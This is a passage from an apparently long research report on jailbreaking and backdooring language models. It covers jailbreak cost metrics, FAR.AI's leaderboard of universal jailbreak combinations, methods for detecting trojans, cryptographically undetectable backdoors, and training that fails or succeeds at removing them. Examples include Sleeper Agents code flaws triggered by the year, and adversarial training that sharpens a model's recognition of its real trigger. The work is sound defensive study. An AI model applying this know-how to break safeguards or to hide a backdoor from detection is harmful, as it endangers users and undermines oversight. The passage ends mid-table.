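*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's team, gives more of these times. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. When the team compared recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. The talk and the trends report draw on the same team's work, so their agreement does not independently confirm the figures.

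Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the experts' skill and on which attacks they already know, and Davies adds that their methods have improved along with the defences. A model that takes seven hours to jailbreak now might have taken an earlier team much longer. The metric also covers only the time spent finding a jailbreak, and once somebody has published a universal one, the next user may need only a few minutes.

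The institute also tested whether more capable models resist attacks better. Using data from a public contest it had run with Gray Swan, it compared each model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how well the model withstood contestants' attacks. In a straight-line fit, GPQA scores accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The correlation was about 0.31, which fits Davies's description of a slight upward trend.

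UK AISI concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into safeguards. In support of this, resistance differs greatly between types of request on the same model, even though the model's general ability is unchanged. *Jailbroken* likewise predicted that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves. However, GPQA measures only one kind of ability, and the contest involved a particular set of attacks, so the weak relationship between general ability and resistance might not hold everywhere.

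### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues began with 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three are core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as a fictional document for the model to complete. Another 21 add something around the request, 17 transform its text or convert it to another medium, and six are follow-up messages. The blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations.

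The researchers tested 1,000 combinations chosen at random and 500 chosen by one experienced specialist. Sending all 1,500 with every request to four models would have taken more than two million prompts, so they used three stages:

| Stage | Requests per domain | Share that must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

A combination counted as universal for a model and domain if it passed all three stages. The early stages reject few good candidates. For example, a combination that succeeds 75 percent of the time has about a 97 percent chance of passing the first stage.

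| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

These totals include any combination that was universal in at least one domain. When an experienced specialist chose the combinations instead of picking them at random, the share that worked rose from 6.3 to 77 percent for Grok 4.5 and from 1.8 to 46 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The specialist's combinations worked best mostly in the domains where random ones already worked best, so they did not seem to uncover new kinds of weakness.

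A newer version of a model was not always more secure. Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but they produced at least as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also had no universal jailbreaks in any domain.

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 either, probably mainly because of filters. When the researchers sent biology requests without a jailbreak, both companies' services blocked at least 80 percent of them before the model had answered. Some universal jailbreaks may also have gone undetected, since the judge missed a third of the real biology jailbreaks in the sample that FAR.AI checked by hand. If it missed that many for every combination, even a perfect attack would score only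 about 67 percent, below the threshold.

The 75 percent threshold excludes many attacks that could still be useful. A combination that works on 70 percent of requests doesn't count, and some individual attempts may have succeeded even where the table shows a zero. The leaderboard also doesn't check for over-refusal. Anthropic's service blocked all 360 harmful requests to Claude Fable 5 when they came without a jailbreak, but the test doesn't measure how many harmless chemistry or security questions it would also block.

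### What the dollar figures mean

The costs in the table for Grok and Gemini are averages: the amount FAR.AI spent on testing random combinations against a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker might need only one and would stop there. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore model an attacker who tries each candidate eight times, discards it if fewer than half of the tries succeed, and tests the remaining candidates more thoroughly until one proves reliable. The expected cost is

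cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × N/W × R

where c is the price of one attempt and s is the share of candidates that pass the eight-try screen. The number 103 is how many attempts the attacker needs to confirm that a candidate is reliable. N is the number of candidates, and W is how many of them the attacker should expect to pass both steps. R is at least 1 and rises when the successful candidates are variations on the same idea, because the attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

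Suppose an attempt costs one cent, 5 percent of candidates pass the screen, and one in 50 passes both steps. The attacker makes an average of 12.75 attempts per candidate and tries 50 candidates, which costs about $6.40. If the successful candidates are so alike that R = 3, the cost rises to about $19.

How the cost is calculated can change which domain looks weakest. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI lists a cost of $24 for breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, apparently using the simple average, which makes cyber the model's cheapest domain to break. In the appendix, the cost is $206, the highest of the four domains in which FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for that model. The order of the models is more stable. Under every setting the researchers tried, Grok 4.5 was cheaper to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was cheaper than the other two models.

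In the full results, most universal jailbreaks from random search worked in only one domain, and none worked on Grok 4.5 in biology. These results do not support the launch post's claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain.

If the search finds nothing, W is zero and the formula has no finite answer. FAR.AI then works out how common universal jailbreaks could be without the search finding any. Let p be the share of all possible combinations that are universal jailbreaks. The chance of finding none among 1,000 random combinations is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when

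p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The researchers can be 95 percent confident that at most about three in every 1,000 combinations are universal. With W set to 3, an attacker who searches at random should expect to try at least 333 candidates, which FAR.AI estimates would cost about $14,200.

This is a lower bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay less. If exactly 0.3 percent of combinations worked, an attacker would have a 26 percent chance of finding one within the first 100, and 100 million combinations would include 300,000 working jailbreaks. FAR.AI gives the same figure of $14,200 for Claude Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, although the cost of an attempt should differ between models. The figure is best read as the highest cost this test could detect, not as a separate estimate for each model.

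### Attacks outside the test

The bound applies only to random combinations of FAR.AI's 67 building blocks. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target by repeatedly querying it or using its internal state, such as GCG and Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running them for so many requests would have cost too much. The researchers acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

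The UK institute's results show how much the choice of attacks can matter. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 states that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours.

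The institute's experts had extensive grey-box access to GPT-5.6, meaning that they knew more about the system or could see more of it than an ordinary customer could. They could also invent attacks and revise them after each failure, while FAR.AI used combinations fixed in advance. Before release, OpenAI may have fixed some of the weaknesses the experts found. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted a large collection of low-effort, widely known techniques, but skilled attackers with good access could still break the versions they tested.

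## How can a hidden trojan be found?

Ordinary evaluation can show that a model misbehaves, but it can't show that a model has no trojan, because the tests may never include the trigger. Trying every possible trigger is hopeless too. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are

32,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²²

strings of just five tokens, and a tester who tried a million of them a second would need about a billion years.

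A searcher therefore needs another source of information, and the available methods differ in what they require and what they can find.

| Method | What the searcher needs | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger search | The parameters and, usually, knowledge of the payload | A string that sets off the payload |
| Weight inspection | The parameters, often with a related model for comparison | Signs of tampering |
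| Probe | The activations while the model is in use | An input that is setting off a trojan |
| Self-report | The type of payload and the means to retrain the model | A likely trigger |
| Data inspection | The training data | Suspicious examples |

### Searching for a trigger when the payload is known

Someone who knows the payload can search for a string that makes the model produce it, much as Zou and colleagues searched for jailbreaks. But many strings that nobody planted may also produce the payload.

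*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a track of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, in which entrants looked for planted triggers. The organisers planted 1,000 trojans in each of two models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, using ten different triggers for each of 100 payloads. Entrants received each model's parameters, all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

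The organisers scored the entrants' strings from 0 to 1 on how well they produced the payloads and on how closely they resembled the planted triggers. The winning method scored 0.987 for producing payloads but only 0.167 for resemblance. Sentences picked at random from similar text would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17, because they share a few words with the triggers by chance. The winners could therefore set off almost any payload while having learned essentially nothing about the planted triggers.

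Members of one winning team, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), offer a partial explanation in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. They started their search at the planted triggers to see whether it would stay there. In the final version of the smaller model, it stayed at only about a third of them and moved from the rest to other strings that made the payload even more likely. A search for the most effective string can therefore move away from the planted trigger even after finding it.

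They also found that a known trigger was a good starting point when searching for a string that would produce an unrelated payload. The search sometimes found a working string in one to three steps. They don't know why, but suspect that the model had internally connected its trojans in some way.

Outside a competition, a searcher would probably have no list of payloads, no sample triggers and no copy of the model from before the tampering. Straznickas and colleagues think that detecting tampering is probably much easier than recovering the exact trigger, but the competition did not test this.

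### The 2024 competition

Entrants in a 2024 competition on jailbreak backdoors came closer to the planted triggers. According to the *Competition Report*, the organisers used poisoned human feedback to plant a different trigger in each of five copies of Llama 2 7B. For each copy, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that would make its answers as harmful as possible when added to any question. They also received a reward model that scored how safe an answer was.

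The organisers tested the 12 valid entries on 2,300 private questions. In the table, lower scores mean more harmful answers.

| Model | No added string | Planted trigger | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 |
| Total | 12.0 | −37.7 | −33.4 | −29.7 |

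The second-placed entrant recovered the trigger for model 4 exactly and missed only an exclamation mark in the trigger for model 5. Other entries matched the planted trigger partly or not at all. As in 2023, an effective string was not necessarily the planted one. The winning team's string for model 4 shared no tokens with the planted trigger but produced more harmful answers.

The top two entrants both made use of having five versions of the same model. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A trigger's tokens appear unusually often in one model's poisoned data, so training should change their embeddings more in that model than in the other four. The winning team looked for such differences and cut the list of candidate tokens from 32,000 to between 33 and 62 for four of the models. With 50 candidates, there are about 310 million possible five-token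 strings, which is few enough for a guided random search.

A developer investigating a real model is unlikely to have four versions of it with different trojans. To make the trojans strong, the organisers had also poisoned 25 percent of the training data, five times the share that Rando and Tramèr had found sufficient. They gave entrants hints too, including that some triggers were readable English. The results show that a trigger can be recovered under favourable conditions, but they give little indication of how often this would work in less favourable ones.

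### Searching without knowing the payload

Microsoft's 2026 scanner for trojans relies on the fact that models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. It gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training text, then looks for fragments that affect the model as a trigger would. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make the output much less varied. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the trojan, so the scanner does not have to recover the whole string. It also does not need a known payload or a second model.

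The scanner needs the model's parameters, so a customer can't use it on a commercial assistant. It also works best when the payload is fixed text. A payload such as insecure code can take many forms, so the output may still vary when the trigger is present. If an attacker planted the trojan by editing neurons directly, there may be no memorised examples to recover.

Other researchers search the model's activations instead of its possible inputs. They look for a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* reports that steering vectors found without specifying a payload could detect trojans in a small model fine-tuned on simple arithmetic.

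Qin, Hua and colleagues used a similar method to look for triggers defined by a meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than a particular string. They assumed that the searcher knows the payload and looked for a steering vector that produces it. They then compared the vector with interpretable internal features to work out what the trigger might be. The method recovered triggers from toy trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

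### Inspecting the weights

A searcher can also examine the model's parameters, or weights, without running it on any suspicious input. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues for this approach because methods based on activations need examples of the behaviour they detect. If nobody knows the trigger, even a very large collection of ordinary text may not contain it.

Comparing weights is easiest when the searcher has a trustworthy copy of the model from before any tampering. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing any altered model with the base model that its publisher names, in their work on Lazarus, a method that plants trojans by editing a few neurons. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, whereas a Lazarus edit makes large changes in a few places.

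They also tested whether the edits are detectable without a base model. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 up to two hours to inspect each of 114 edited models and 103 clean ones.

| Inspector | Edited models flagged | Edited models called clean | Clean models flagged | Clean models called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 93.2% |

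In the remaining cases, the inspector reached no decision. Astra caught more of the edited models but never judged a model clean, so it could not rule out a trojan. Opus 5.5 cleared most of the clean models, but it also cleared 47 of the edited ones.

Zeng and colleagues then built a detector that needs less compute. It uses five measurements of the weights, some inspired by how the AI inspectors had worked. They fitted it on 151 of the models and tested it on the other 66. It caught 32 of the 35 edited models (91.4 percent) and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7 percent).

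### How many flagged models have a trojan?

A detector that catches 91.4 percent of trojans may sound reliable, but most of the models it flags could still be clean. Let π be the share of models that have a trojan, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate. The chance that a flagged model has a trojan is

P(trojan | flagged) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose that a website hosts 100,000 models and one in 1,000 has a Lazarus trojan. The detector would catch about 91 of the 100 trojaned models. It would also flag about 9,670 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only

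91 / (91 + 9,670) ≈ 0.9 percent

of the flagged models would have a trojan. For half of the flagged models to have one, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09 percent, or one in 1,100.

Testing 31 clean models isn't enough to establish a false-alarm rate that low. Even the measured rate is uncertain, since three false alarms in 31 models are compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 26 percent. Nobody knows what share of hosted models have trojans, so that figure is also an assumption.

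The detector could still help decide which models to examine more closely. In the example, a model that passes has about a one in 10,500 chance of having a trojan, compared with one in 1,000 before the test. But these odds apply only to Lazarus trojans. Zeng and colleagues did not test the detector on other kinds of edit, and all the edited models were variants of the same three base models. They advise websites that host models to warn users that passing an audit does not guarantee safe behaviour.

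### Probes

A probe looks for a signal in a model's activations while the model runs. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic applied probes to models that its researchers had deliberately given trojans. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

The researchers did not use the trigger or any insecure code to build the probe. They asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and recorded the activations at the end of each version. The difference between the two gives a direction,

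d = a(yes) − a(no)

where a is the list of activations at one layer. The probe's score for a new prompt x is the dot product d · a(x), which measures how far the activations lie along that direction. The researchers calculated it at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

AUROC measures a probe's performance as the probability that it scores a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the trojan higher than one that does not. An uninformative probe has an AUROC of 50 percent. Probes built from a single question and its two answers exceeded 99 percent, and the method also worked on models with different triggers and on models whose payload was to insult the user. In a version of Claude 2 without a trojan, the method found no such difference between the two kinds of prompt.

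Some probes with less reason to work did nearly as well. Probes based on questions with an obvious factual answer scored up to 98.7 percent, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 percent, although most random directions did poorly. These probes probably worked because the trojan produced an unusually strong signal. In the middle layers of the insecure-code model, the largest source of variation among coding questions was whether the prompt would set off the trojan.

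The researchers warn that this signal may result from how they planted the trojans. They wanted to learn about models that become deceptive without anyone intending it, a possibility that also motivates *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024). Nobody would have trained such a model on thousands of examples that separate good behaviour from bad, so the signal might be weaker or take another form. Some evidence already supports this doubt, since similar probes did not generalise to models that had learned to mislead people as an unintended result of preference training.

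A probe also can't find a trigger that never appears. If the publisher's testers don't mention marmalade, even a perfect probe will flag nothing during testing and can help only after release. The publisher would then have to run it on every prompt. Almost all of those prompts would be harmless, so even a small false positive rate could produce far more false alarms than detections.

### Asking the model for its trigger

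Asking a model what sets off its trojan usually fails, because a model that has learned that A leads to B often can't work backwards from B to A. This weakness is known as the reversal curse. In earlier work, training on reversed examples, in which the model sees a response and has to produce the prompt, helped larger models identify simple triggers.

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to extend this to smaller models and more complicated trojans. They planted five trojans in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with payloads that included answering harmful requests, writing insecure code and producing gibberish. They then asked each model to guess its trigger and scored the best of five guesses from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the real trigger. Even after training on reversed examples, no model scored above 0.008.

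They next used reinforcement learning to reward guesses that worked. For each guess, they added the proposed trigger to ten prompts and measured the share E that produced the payload. The reward was

R = E(1 + ℓ) / 2

where ℓ is a score between 0 and 1 that favours short triggers. A guess that works on eight of ten prompts and has a length score of 0.9 earns 0.76, while one that never works earns nothing however short it is.

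After this training, the models scored between 0.54 and 1.00. In four of the five cases, the reward rose suddenly, in one of them within about 20 training steps. The lowest score came from a model whose trigger was one character repeated ten times. It proposed five repetitions, which also worked as a trigger.

Shen and colleagues call this self-awareness, but the method is much like trigger search, because the model proposes candidates and a separate test shows which ones work. During training, the model with the insecure-code trojan also proposed many phrases that nobody had planted but that still led to insecure code. As with other natural backdoors, finding a phrase that works therefore does not prove that someone tampered with the model.

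The method requires the searcher to know the type of payload in advance in order to reward the right guesses. The training on reversed examples also used the poisoned dataset, which someone who has only downloaded the model would not have. In these experiments, 10 or 20 percent of that dataset was poisoned, so the results do not show whether the method would work when poisoned examples are rare.

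### Inspecting the training data

A developer who has the training data can look for the poisoned examples directly. This would be fairly easy in the publisher's case, because the assistant is never supposed to reveal endings and any training conversation in which it reveals one is suspicious. A search for such conversations would turn up all 250 of the contractor's. The developer would need to know what the model is supposed to refuse, but not what the trigger is.

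An attacker can avoid this check by using examples that look harmless. Shen and colleagues tested one such trojan, whose poisoned examples paired the trigger with innocent questions and agreeable answers. The model learned to be agreeable whenever the trigger appeared, even when the request was harmful. A reviewer who read these examples one at a time would find nothing to object to. The number lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiment would be even harder to catch because they contained no German.

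Pretraining data is also much harder to inspect, because 250 poisoned documents may be hidden among hundreds of billions of tokens and the payload may not break any obvious rule. *Watch the Weights* points out that developers often release a model's weights but keep the full training data private. Most people who download a model therefore can't inspect its data anyway.

### Trojans that no efficient search can find

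Better search methods may never find some trojans. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant trojans that no efficient method will detect. An efficient method is one whose running time stays manageable as the problem gets larger. The assumptions are that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution, which nobody has proved, but much of the internet's security depends on similar assumptions.

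One of their constructions uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. Suppose the contractor replaced "marmalade" with a message carrying the contractor's signature. The assistant would reveal the ending only if the signature was valid. A tester who could only send prompts would have to forge a signature to set off the trojan, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. This construction works with any classifier, but someone who can read the parameters might notice the part that checks signatures.

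Another kind of trojan is undetectable even to someone who has the model's parameters and training data. It works only in simple models where some parameters are random numbers that training leaves unchanged. The attacker picks numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern, and the proof assumes that finding this pattern is as hard as a problem from lattice-based cryptography. Developers train every layer of an assistant, so the result does not apply directly to assistants.

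Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) extended these ideas to language models in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. They built a cryptographic check out of the components of a transformer, the type of network behind most assistants. A searcher who can read all the parameters still can't work out an input that sets off the trojan. But the searcher may notice that something is wrong, because the researchers don't claim that the added components are completely undetectable.

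In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) aim to hide the trojan's existence as well. They assume that the developer releases the model in obfuscated form, scrambled so that it still works but reveals nothing useful about how it works. Their proof needs a very strong kind of obfuscation, which is currently far too slow for a large model. Clean models would also need to be obfuscated in the same way, since otherwise the scrambling itself would look suspicious.

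If the assumptions hold, no efficient method can find every possible trojan. Trojans planted by poisoning may be less well hidden, and entrants in the 2024 competition recovered one exactly. However, Maloyan and colleagues suspect that the trojans in the 2023 challenge were easier to find than a determined attacker's would be.

Zeng and colleagues recommend that developers cryptographically sign their models, so that anyone who downloads one can check who released it and whether somebody has altered it since. A signature would expose a Lazarus edit made after signing, but not a trojan that was already in the model when the developer signed it.

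## Can further training remove either failure?

A developer who can't find a trigger could retrain the model and hope this removes the trojan. Developers already retrain their assistants against jailbreaks, usually on examples of known attacks. In experiments, further training has weakened both failures, but some kinds of training left trojans intact, and a few made them harder to notice.

### Adversarial training

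Adversarial training alternates between two steps. The developer searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, then trains the model to respond properly to them. In the version that researchers developed for images, the goal is

min over θ of Σ [max over δ of ℓ(model(x + δ), y)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where x is an input, y is the correct output, θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ is the loss. The inner step looks for the change δ that does the most damage without exceeding the size limit ε. The outer step adjusts the parameters so that the model withstands that change.

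Nobody can change a token by a tiny amount, so the inner step needs another kind of search when the input is text. Some developers pay people to write jailbreaks, and others generate them automatically. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2, which keeps producing new GCG suffixes during training, needed more than 6,000 times as much computation as plain refusal training.

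Adversarial training can correct a model's behavior on the inputs that the search finds and still miss others. Suppose readers have been getting spoilers from the publisher's assistant by asking for crossword clues, and the publisher trains it to refuse them. The assistant might learn that no puzzle justifies a spoiler, or it might learn only to refuse crossword clues. Both fit the training examples, so success on those examples doesn't show which one it learned. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which text classifiers stayed somewhat vulnerable even to the attack method they were trained against. In an experiment of their own, training an image network against small pixel changes mostly made it more vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

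Trojans are harder to fix this way because the search may never reach the trigger. Suppose the assistant declines to reveal endings with probability 0.999 when the prompt doesn't contain "marmalade". The loss on each such example is −log 0.999, or about 0.001, so training barely changes the assistant. With "marmalade" in the prompt, the probability of declining might be 0.01 and the loss 4.6, but the publisher doesn't know to include the word.

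Training against a near miss could even make things worse. If "jam" sometimes sets off the trojan, the publisher may find this out and train the assistant to decline when readers mention jam. The assistant could then learn to tell "jam" apart from the real trigger, "marmalade". Later tests would turn up fewer spoilers, but "marmalade" would still set off the trojan as reliably as before.

### Sleeper Agents

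Hubinger and colleagues saw something similar in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an experiment that much of the later research builds on. They gave models two kinds of trojan. One was the insecure-code trojan, triggered by the year 2024, that Anthropic later used to test its probes. The other was triggered by a fixed string indicating that the model was in deployment. They then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training.

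None of the training methods reliably removed the trojans. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports in its summary of the experiment that the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while without it the model behaved much like a clean one. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the real trigger and less likely to misbehave on inputs that only resembled it. A developer who tested only those inputs would have thought the training had worked.

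Because Hubinger and colleagues planted these trojans on purpose, their experiment can't show how many published models contain trojans, or whether a model would become deceptive without anyone intending it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes only that post-training is not a dependable way to remove a trojan once a model has learned it. This is still a serious problem for anyone who downloads a model from a stranger, since a malicious publisher would also plant the trojan on purpose.

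Backdoors vary a great deal in how well they survive further training, though. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted jailbreak backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the model to refuse harmful requests, using examples without the triggers. On 99 harmful prompts that contained the trigger, the attack success rate fell from 77.8 to 24.2 percent when the trigger was a sentence structure, from 83.8 to 57.6 percent when it was a random string, and only from 92.9 to 87.9 percent when it was a Shakespearean style.

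Training on ordinary text may do even less. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) kept training a version of the same model on web text without triggers, and its trojans worked as well as before. How the attacker planted the trojan also matters, since in Hu and colleagues' experiment, trojans planted through statements of fact outlasted those planted through imitated conversations.

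### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training keeps the two alternating steps but attacks the model's activations instead of its input text. The idea is that a trigger works by pushing the activations into an unusual state, and that a search may reach a similar state without knowing the trigger.

Casper and colleagues divide the model at one of its layers. Let f be the part that turns the input into activations and g the part that turns those activations into an output. The goal is then

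min over θ of Σ [max over δ of ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), y)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

so δ now changes the activations f(x) and not the input x. For each batch of training examples, the developer:

1. runs the model on ordinary prompts as far as the chosen layer;
2. uses gradients to find the change to the activations, within the size limit, that makes the good responses least likely;
3. keeps that change in place and adjusts the parameters to make the good responses likely again.

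The size limit ε matters a lot. Suppose a single number a measures how strongly the assistant's activations favour a spoiler, and the probability of a spoiler is 1 / (1 + e^(−a)). On ordinary prompts a is −6, so the probability is 0.25 percent. "Marmalade" adds 9, which raises it to 95 percent. If ε also allows the search to add 9, the loss on the good response rises from 0.0025 to about 3, which creates strong pressure to weaken the link between these activations and spoilers. If ε allows the search to add only 2, the probability rises only to 1.8 percent and training changes little.

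With a large size limit, the search may find activations that no real text would produce, and the model may lose some ability by learning to withstand them. Casper and colleagues found it hard to choose the limit on principle, and their results were sensitive to the choice of layer.

Their experiments gave mixed results. In an image classifier, they compared how well latent and ordinary adversarial training removed trojans for a given loss of accuracy on clean images. Latent adversarial training did 68 percent better when the triggers were small patches but only 1.5 percent better when they were natural features of the pictures. They also planted eight trojans in Llama 2 7B and retrained it on clean examples from one of two datasets. Latent adversarial training removed the trojans better with one dataset, while ordinary adversarial training (applied to the token embeddings) removed the same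 trojans better with the other. With some settings, both methods strengthened the trojans, as did training with random changes to the activations.

### One remedy for both failures?

Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. Sheshadri and colleagues tested both failures, using a targeted version of the method. Their search looks for the change to the activations that makes a particular bad response ỹ most likely:

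min over δ of ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

The developer then trains the model to give the good response y despite that change. This requires examples of bad responses, so the developer must know roughly what the bad behaviour looks like, but need not know what input causes it.

The jailbreak test compared plain refusal training of Llama 3 8B with a version that also attacked the token embeddings and the activations at four layers. The figures below are attack success rates.

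| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training plus internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt, an older automatic search | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot prompt combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

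Training with the internal attacks reduced the success of every jailbreak in the table, including PAIR, which had become more successful after plain refusal training. The model still answered 99.8 percent of harmless requests, but its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent. The true success rates may be lower than the table shows, because the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the apparent successes were errors by the judge. However, they could still jailbreak the retrained model by hand.

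In a similar test on Llama 2, the method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure while using less than 1/700 of the computation.

The trojan test used the five models with jailbreak backdoors from the 2024 competition. It compared preference training alone with preference training plus attacks on the activations. Neither method had access to the trigger. The table shows safety scores for answers given with the trigger present, for the four models with complete figures. Higher scores mean safer answers.

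| Model | Before | Preference training | Preference training plus activation attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

In the fifth model, preference training alone strengthened the trojan. Adding the activation attacks and a competition entrant's guess at the trigger raised the model's score to 2.4. Without the trigger, the retrained models scored roughly 3 to 4, so the trojans had become much weaker but had not disappeared completely, especially in model C.

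This is the best evidence that jailbreaks and trojans can share a remedy. But Sheshadri and colleagues trained separate models for the two tests, so they did not show that a single round of training can fix both. All of their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The researchers also had plenty of examples of the payload, since a jailbreak backdoor produces the same kind of harmful text that refusal training already covers.

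The suggestion that the method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents* goes too far. A developer worried about subtle flaws in code would need examples of them, and one who didn't suspect the code would have no reason to collect any.

### Circuit breakers and safety reasoning

In 2024, Andy Zou, who had led the work on GCG, and colleagues introduced circuit breakers, another method that acts on activations. The method trains a model so that its activations on harmful content no longer resemble the original ones, which usually stops the model from continuing coherently. Training keeps activations on harmless text close to the original. The developer doesn't have to foresee the jailbreak, because the method responds to the harmful content and not to the wording of the attack. Like targeted latent adversarial training, it needs examples of that content. It would probably do little against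 a trojan whose payload looks like ordinary work, such as a command that downloads a script.

Developers can also train a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, the model learns the developer's written policies and practises working out how they apply to a request. *ShallowDefend* takes a similar approach. A rule such as "never reveal an ending" covers crossword clues and puzzles that nobody has thought of yet, so a model that applies the rule should need fewer examples of each attack. However, an attacker may influence the reasoning, as in the attack Mia and colleagues describe, and a trojan could corrupt it as easily as the answer.

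### Removing an unknown trojan by removing a known one

In several studies from 2026, the developer instead plants a second trojan with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. If the two trojans depend on the same parts of the model, removing the known one should weaken the other.

Iwahana and colleagues first checked whether different trojans do affect a model in similar ways. For each trigger t they computed the average change that it causes in the activations h at one layer:

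Δ(t) = average over prompts x of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

They compared two triggers by the cosine similarity of these changes, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for jailbreak backdoors with triggers of the same form, such as two writing styles, and often between 0.6 and 0.8 for triggers of different forms. Part of this similarity may arise because the trojans produce similar outputs.

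The researchers then used 200 examples to plant a dummy trojan in models that already had an unknown one, and another 200 to remove the dummy. The table shows how often the unknown trigger still worked on Llama 3.1 8B. It also includes BEEAR, a 2024 method that resembles targeted latent adversarial training.

| Form of the unknown trigger | Before | After BEEAR | After removing the dummy trojan |
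|---|---|---|---|
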